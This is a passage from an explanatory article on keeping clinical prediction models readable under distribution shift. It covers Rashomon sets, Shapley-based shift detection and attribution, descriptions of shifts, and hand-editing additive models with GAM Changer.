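Guidotti and Ruggieri also tried resampling, which copies cases with the rarer outcome or drops cases with the more common one. Resampling made the choice of inputs less consistent, while cutting the list of inputs before training made it more consistent. Including each ill patient five times in the training data has the same effect as giving each a weight of five, so the resampling result is fairly direct evidence of how label-shift weights affect a readable model.

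Ensembles multiply what people have to read. A hundred trees with seven questions each contain 700 questions, and no single tree determines the prediction. Additive models are an exception, because averaging several of them in log odds produces another additive model, whose curve for each input is the average of the separate curves. A hospital could therefore average models trained on different samples and still have one graph per input to check.

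Methods that learn invariant features, such as IRM and CORAL, usually combine many inputs into new, unnamed features. A rule that predicts illness when "feature 17 is above 0.4" is short, but a doctor cannot judge whether it will keep working. The causal approach of Subbaswamy and colleagues avoids this problem when it only chooses among named inputs and leaves the final model in a readable form.

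| Remedy | Is the model still readable? | What people need to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration, or correcting predictions for label shift | Yes | The baseline and overall scale |
| Reweighting, worst-group training or retraining | Yes, if the type and size of model stay the same | The whole model |
| Ensemble of trees or networks | No, in practice | Too much to check |
| Ensemble of additive models | Yes | Every averaged curve |
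| Learned invariant features | Usually not | What each feature means |
| Choosing inputs with a causal diagram | Yes | The diagram and the new model |

### The cost of staying readable

A hospital that insists on a comprehensible model may have to give up some accuracy even before any shift occurs. In 2022, researchers measured this loss on 90 public tabular datasets. They counted a model as comprehensible only if it had at most seven parts, such as rules or weights. The best black box had a higher F1 score than the best comprehensible model on 69% of the datasets. The gap was small on most datasets and very large on a few, and on some the comprehensible model was clearly better.

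Black boxes tended to have a larger advantage when a straight line could not separate the two outcomes. Training the small model to copy the best black box's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes could recover a little of the lost performance, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some noise.

The limit of seven parts would exclude the pneumonia model, which has 56 terms and was about as accurate as competing models. Models of that kind may therefore lose less accuracy. But the researchers split each dataset at random, so they measured the loss on past data and did not find out which models would do better in deployment.

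There is a theoretical reason to expect that keeping a model comprehensible will sacrifice little accuracy on many problems. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best one. The name comes from the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for many different models fitting the same data about equally well. If the best model is wrong for 10% of cases and the margin is two percentage points, the set includes every available model that is wrong for at most 12%. Under fairly weak assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Finding that model can be hard, so the paper suggests first running many different algorithms to judge whether the search is worthwhile.

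The Rashomon set could also help with shift. D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with the same score on past data may behave differently elsewhere. If the models are readable, an expert can read several and choose one that does not use the make of the scanner. This works only if the set contains a sound model. In the earlier X-ray example, the model based on the lungs was five points less accurate on past data than the rule about portable scans, so a set with a two-point margin would exclude it.

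Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, ask whether near-best models stay near-best after the data change. They prove that under a small covariate shift, any model within ε/2 of the best in past data is within ε of the best in deployment data. The condition is

KL(past, new) ≤ ε²/8,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A hospital could then choose a replacement from the models it already has, although all of them might have become less accurate.

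The guarantee covers only very small shifts. If ε is four percentage points, the divergence can be at most 0.0002. With age group as the only input, the share of older patients could rise only from 20% to about 20.8%. If the share rises to 70%, as on the ward in the earlier example, the divergence is about 0.53 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

Hsu and colleagues also changed some of the cases in four datasets and listed the near-best decision trees again. After they changed 6% of the cases, more than 80% of the original trees were still on the list. But they had widened the margin for counting a tree as near-best in proportion to the number of changed cases, and by their formula a 6% change adds 12 percentage points to that margin. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the same trees would still be good enough to use.

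A hospital that keeps many trees in reserve can also switch to a different one without retraining if the current tree begins to fail on some group of patients. Hsu and colleagues found that the trees least like the original were the most likely to withstand an attack designed against the original. However, publishing many different trees also made it easier to reconstruct the training records, which is a privacy risk when those records describe patients.

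### Do simpler models hold up better?

Someone might accept a less accurate model if its accuracy fell less after a shift. A simple model has fewer inputs that can change and less capacity to fit chance details of past data. Guidotti and Ruggieri found some support for the second point, since the models that used the same inputs most consistently also overfitted the least. But they tested every model on cases from the same dataset as its training cases, so their results do not show what happens to accuracy under shift.

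Aaronson and colleagues tested this in their census experiment. The model with 102 columns lost much less accuracy between California and Texas than the one with 702. A model with only eight columns lost about as little as the one with 102, but it was five points less accurate in both states.

Simplicity did not help in other cases. DeGrave and colleagues' simpler networks did no better than their more complex ones on X-rays from new hospitals. Epic's first sepsis model did worse than its more complicated successor, although Epic also changed things other than the type of model.

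A short model can also be fragile because so much depends on each input, which makes simplicity alone a poor guide to robustness. Hsu and colleagues prove that an attacker can greatly increase the errors of a short rule list by altering a few inputs in each case, or just one if every rule tests a single input. For example, Rudin's three rules for predicting arrest predict it for a man of 20 with no prior offences but not for the same man at 21, so one wrong digit in his age reverses the prediction. Ordinary shift could have a similar effect without an attacker, for instance if a hospital changed how it records one important input.

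### Detecting shift through explanations

Some researchers have tried to make the statistical methods themselves easier to interpret. Most shift detectors compare inputs or predictions. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare explanations. For each case, they calculate how much every input moved the prediction away from the average prediction. These amounts are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a gain among the players who produced it. In a linear model with independent inputs, the value for input j is

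weight of j × (value of j in this case − average value of j).

A second model classifies explanations as coming from past or new cases, much as other detectors classify the cases themselves. If it can tell them apart, its weights show which inputs' contributions have changed.

Monitoring a model's explanations can reveal a shift that monitoring its predictions would miss. Suppose a model adds two inputs. In past data the first averages 0.5 and the second 1.5, and after the shift the two distributions swap places. The average prediction stays at 2 and the spread of predictions doesn't change, so a detector that monitors only predictions misses the shift. The explanations show that the first input's average contribution has risen by 1 and the second's has fallen by 1.

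The method also ignores changes in an input that has no effect on the model, because that input's Shapley value is always zero. An input detector would report such changes, so an engineer using this method would waste less time on shifts that cannot affect the predictions. But like a detector that monitors only predictions, the method does not detect when an input the model ignores starts to influence the outcome.

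Mougan and colleagues tried the method on American census data. They trained a model on Californians in 2014 to predict who commuted for more than 20 minutes, then applied it to people across the United States in 2018. The explanations had changed least for Californians and most for people in Puerto Rico, with citizenship status contributing most to the difference. They could not infer from this how much accuracy the model had lost, and they acknowledge that their method cannot detect concept shift.

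A neural network's explanations are post-hoc, so Rudin's objections to such explanations apply. An additive model needs no separate explanation, because the height of each curve is the input's contribution. Staff could monitor those heights and see a change in the same graphs the doctors had approved.

### Dividing a loss of accuracy among its causes

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can try to estimate how much each change contributed to a fall in accuracy. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) also use Shapley values in *Why did the Model Fail?*, but to divide the loss of performance among changes in the data rather than a prediction among inputs.

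In the earlier example, the model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 75% of older ones, and the share under 65 falls from 80% to 30%. Suppose the disease also takes a different course in the older patients on the new ward, and the model is right for only 65% of them. The table shows overall accuracy under each change alone and under both together.

| Mix of ages | Accuracy for older patients | Overall accuracy |
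|---|---|---|
| Past | 75% | 91% |
| New | 75% | 81% |
| Past | 65% | 89% |
| New | 65% | 74% |

The total fall is 17 points. If the mix of ages changes first, it costs 10 points and the new course of the disease costs another 7. If the disease changes first, it costs 2 points and the new mix costs 15. Neither order is more correct than the other, so the Shapley value averages them:

share due to the mix of ages = (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.5 points

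share due to the disease = (7 + 2) / 2 = 4.5 points.

The two shares add up to 17 and suggest different responses. For the larger one, the developers could collect more data on older patients, for whom the model's predictions have always been poor. For the smaller one, they need recent outcomes, because the old labels no longer describe the disease.

The hospital can observe only the first and last rows of the table. Zhang and colleagues estimate the others with importance weights. The number of rows doubles with each possible cause, so ten causes would require 1,024 rows. Analysts use approximations when there are many causes.

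Researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from the American Midwest, deliberately leaving out some older patients, and applied it to 250 patients from the South. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366, which means the predictions were worse. By the method's estimate, the change in ages accounted for 0.0108 of this rise, or 29.5%. When the researchers added more older Midwestern patients to the training data, the gap between the two regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients alone or on both groups combined.

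The researchers knew that the difference in ages should appear among the causes because they had created it, but nobody knew the right answer for the rest of the loss. The method also requires a diagram of what causes what, and its answer depends on that diagram. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the same fall in performance would be due entirely to the inputs if the inputs cause the outcome, and entirely to the outcome if the outcome causes the inputs. Past data generally cannot show which diagram is right. The calculation therefore needs the same kind of knowledge that Freitas wants people to use when they read a model, although here they apply it to the data.

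### Describing what has changed

An alarm is more useful if people can understand what set it off. Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift as a set of moves that would turn the old data into the new. The moves that fit best may be far too complicated to read, so they limit them. One version changes only k of the inputs. Another divides the cases into k groups and moves each group by a fixed amount. A score shows how much of the shift the description captures:

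share explained = 1 − (distance left after the moves) / (original distance).

If the original distance is 50 and the moves reduce it to 20, they explain 60% of the shift. A person can raise k for a fuller description or lower it for a simpler one.

One example compared men with women in American census data from 1994. On average, women were about 20 percentage points less likely than men to earn more than $50,000. Dividing people into four groups showed that the difference was largest among middle-aged people with bachelor's degrees. Nearly all the men in that group had high incomes, compared with 38% of the women. A hospital could use the same method to learn that its patients were older than before mainly on one ward.

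High-dimensional data are harder to describe briefly. Kulinski and Inouye compared online comments about women with comments about men, using about 30,000 words as inputs. Their best ten-word description explained only 16.8% of the difference. For tissue images from five hospitals, they used a network to redraw one hospital's images in the style of another's, which made differences in staining easy to see. That network may fail to show other kinds of change, since a similar one did not reproduce some large changes in photographs of faces.

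These descriptions do not depend on any model, so they cannot show whether a shift is harmful. They also describe correlations that people may mistake for causes. Kulinski and Inouye did not test whether the descriptions help people make better decisions about a deployed model.

### Editing the model by hand

An expert who knows what has changed may be able to correct a readable model directly. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making such corrections. It displays the curves of an additive model and lets a person flatten part of a curve, draw a straight line between two points or force a section to keep rising. After each edit, it recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which patients the edit affects. It also keeps a history of edits, so people can record their reasons and undo mistakes.

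A doctor on the team used it to edit a model that predicted which children should receive treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures of 103–104 °F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The doctor flattened the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were. The doctor decided against straightening the risk curve for fast breathing because that would have erased a plateau that probably had a sound explanation, since asthma and other lung problems also make children breathe faster.

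The team also edited Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma and raised the predicted risk for people over 100, which had been the same as for people about 30 years younger. The second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and produced two more false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The small loss is reassuring about the other patients, but 28 cases are too few to show whether the edit was right. The tool also showed that the edit mostly affected women, who tend to live longer.

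Experts do not always agree on what to edit. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan repayment model that rated people with almost no debt as less likely to repay than people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one to avoid penalising people without debt. Another wanted to consult financial experts first. One participant preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, and another worried that people could add whatever relationship they wanted.

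Editing's advantage over the statistical remedies is that it can happen before any new data arrive. If a hospital decides to send more asthmatic patients home, a doctor can change the asthma term that day. But the change lasts only until the next retraining. If the new training data still come mostly from patients who received intensive care, the model will relearn the old pattern, and someone will have to repeat the edit.

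### Testing and use by 2026

There is still little evidence that these methods work in practice. Zhang and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and recommend further evaluation before anyone relies on it. Mougan and colleagues used simulated data and census records. Model editing is closest to practical use. GAM Changer is part of InterpretML, a popular open-source toolkit, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues reported that a large hospital would adapt the edited sepsis model. But they did not test whether editing made either medical model more accurate on later patients or in another hospital.

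Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) write in *dashi* that developers of clinical models frequently skip even simpler analyses of shift, partly because they lack accessible software. Their free program, also called dashi, draws maps of how the data change over time or between hospitals. It measures each change on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that do not overlap. The change in age groups in the example above would score about 0.44.

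Fernández-Narro and colleagues reduce complicated data to at most three dimensions so that people can read the plots, and they accept that this loses some information. Their program also trains tree ensembles on data from one period or hospital and tests them on data from the others to show where performance falls. The version released in 2026 does not let a hospital test its own model this way, so the results may not apply to the model its doctors are using.
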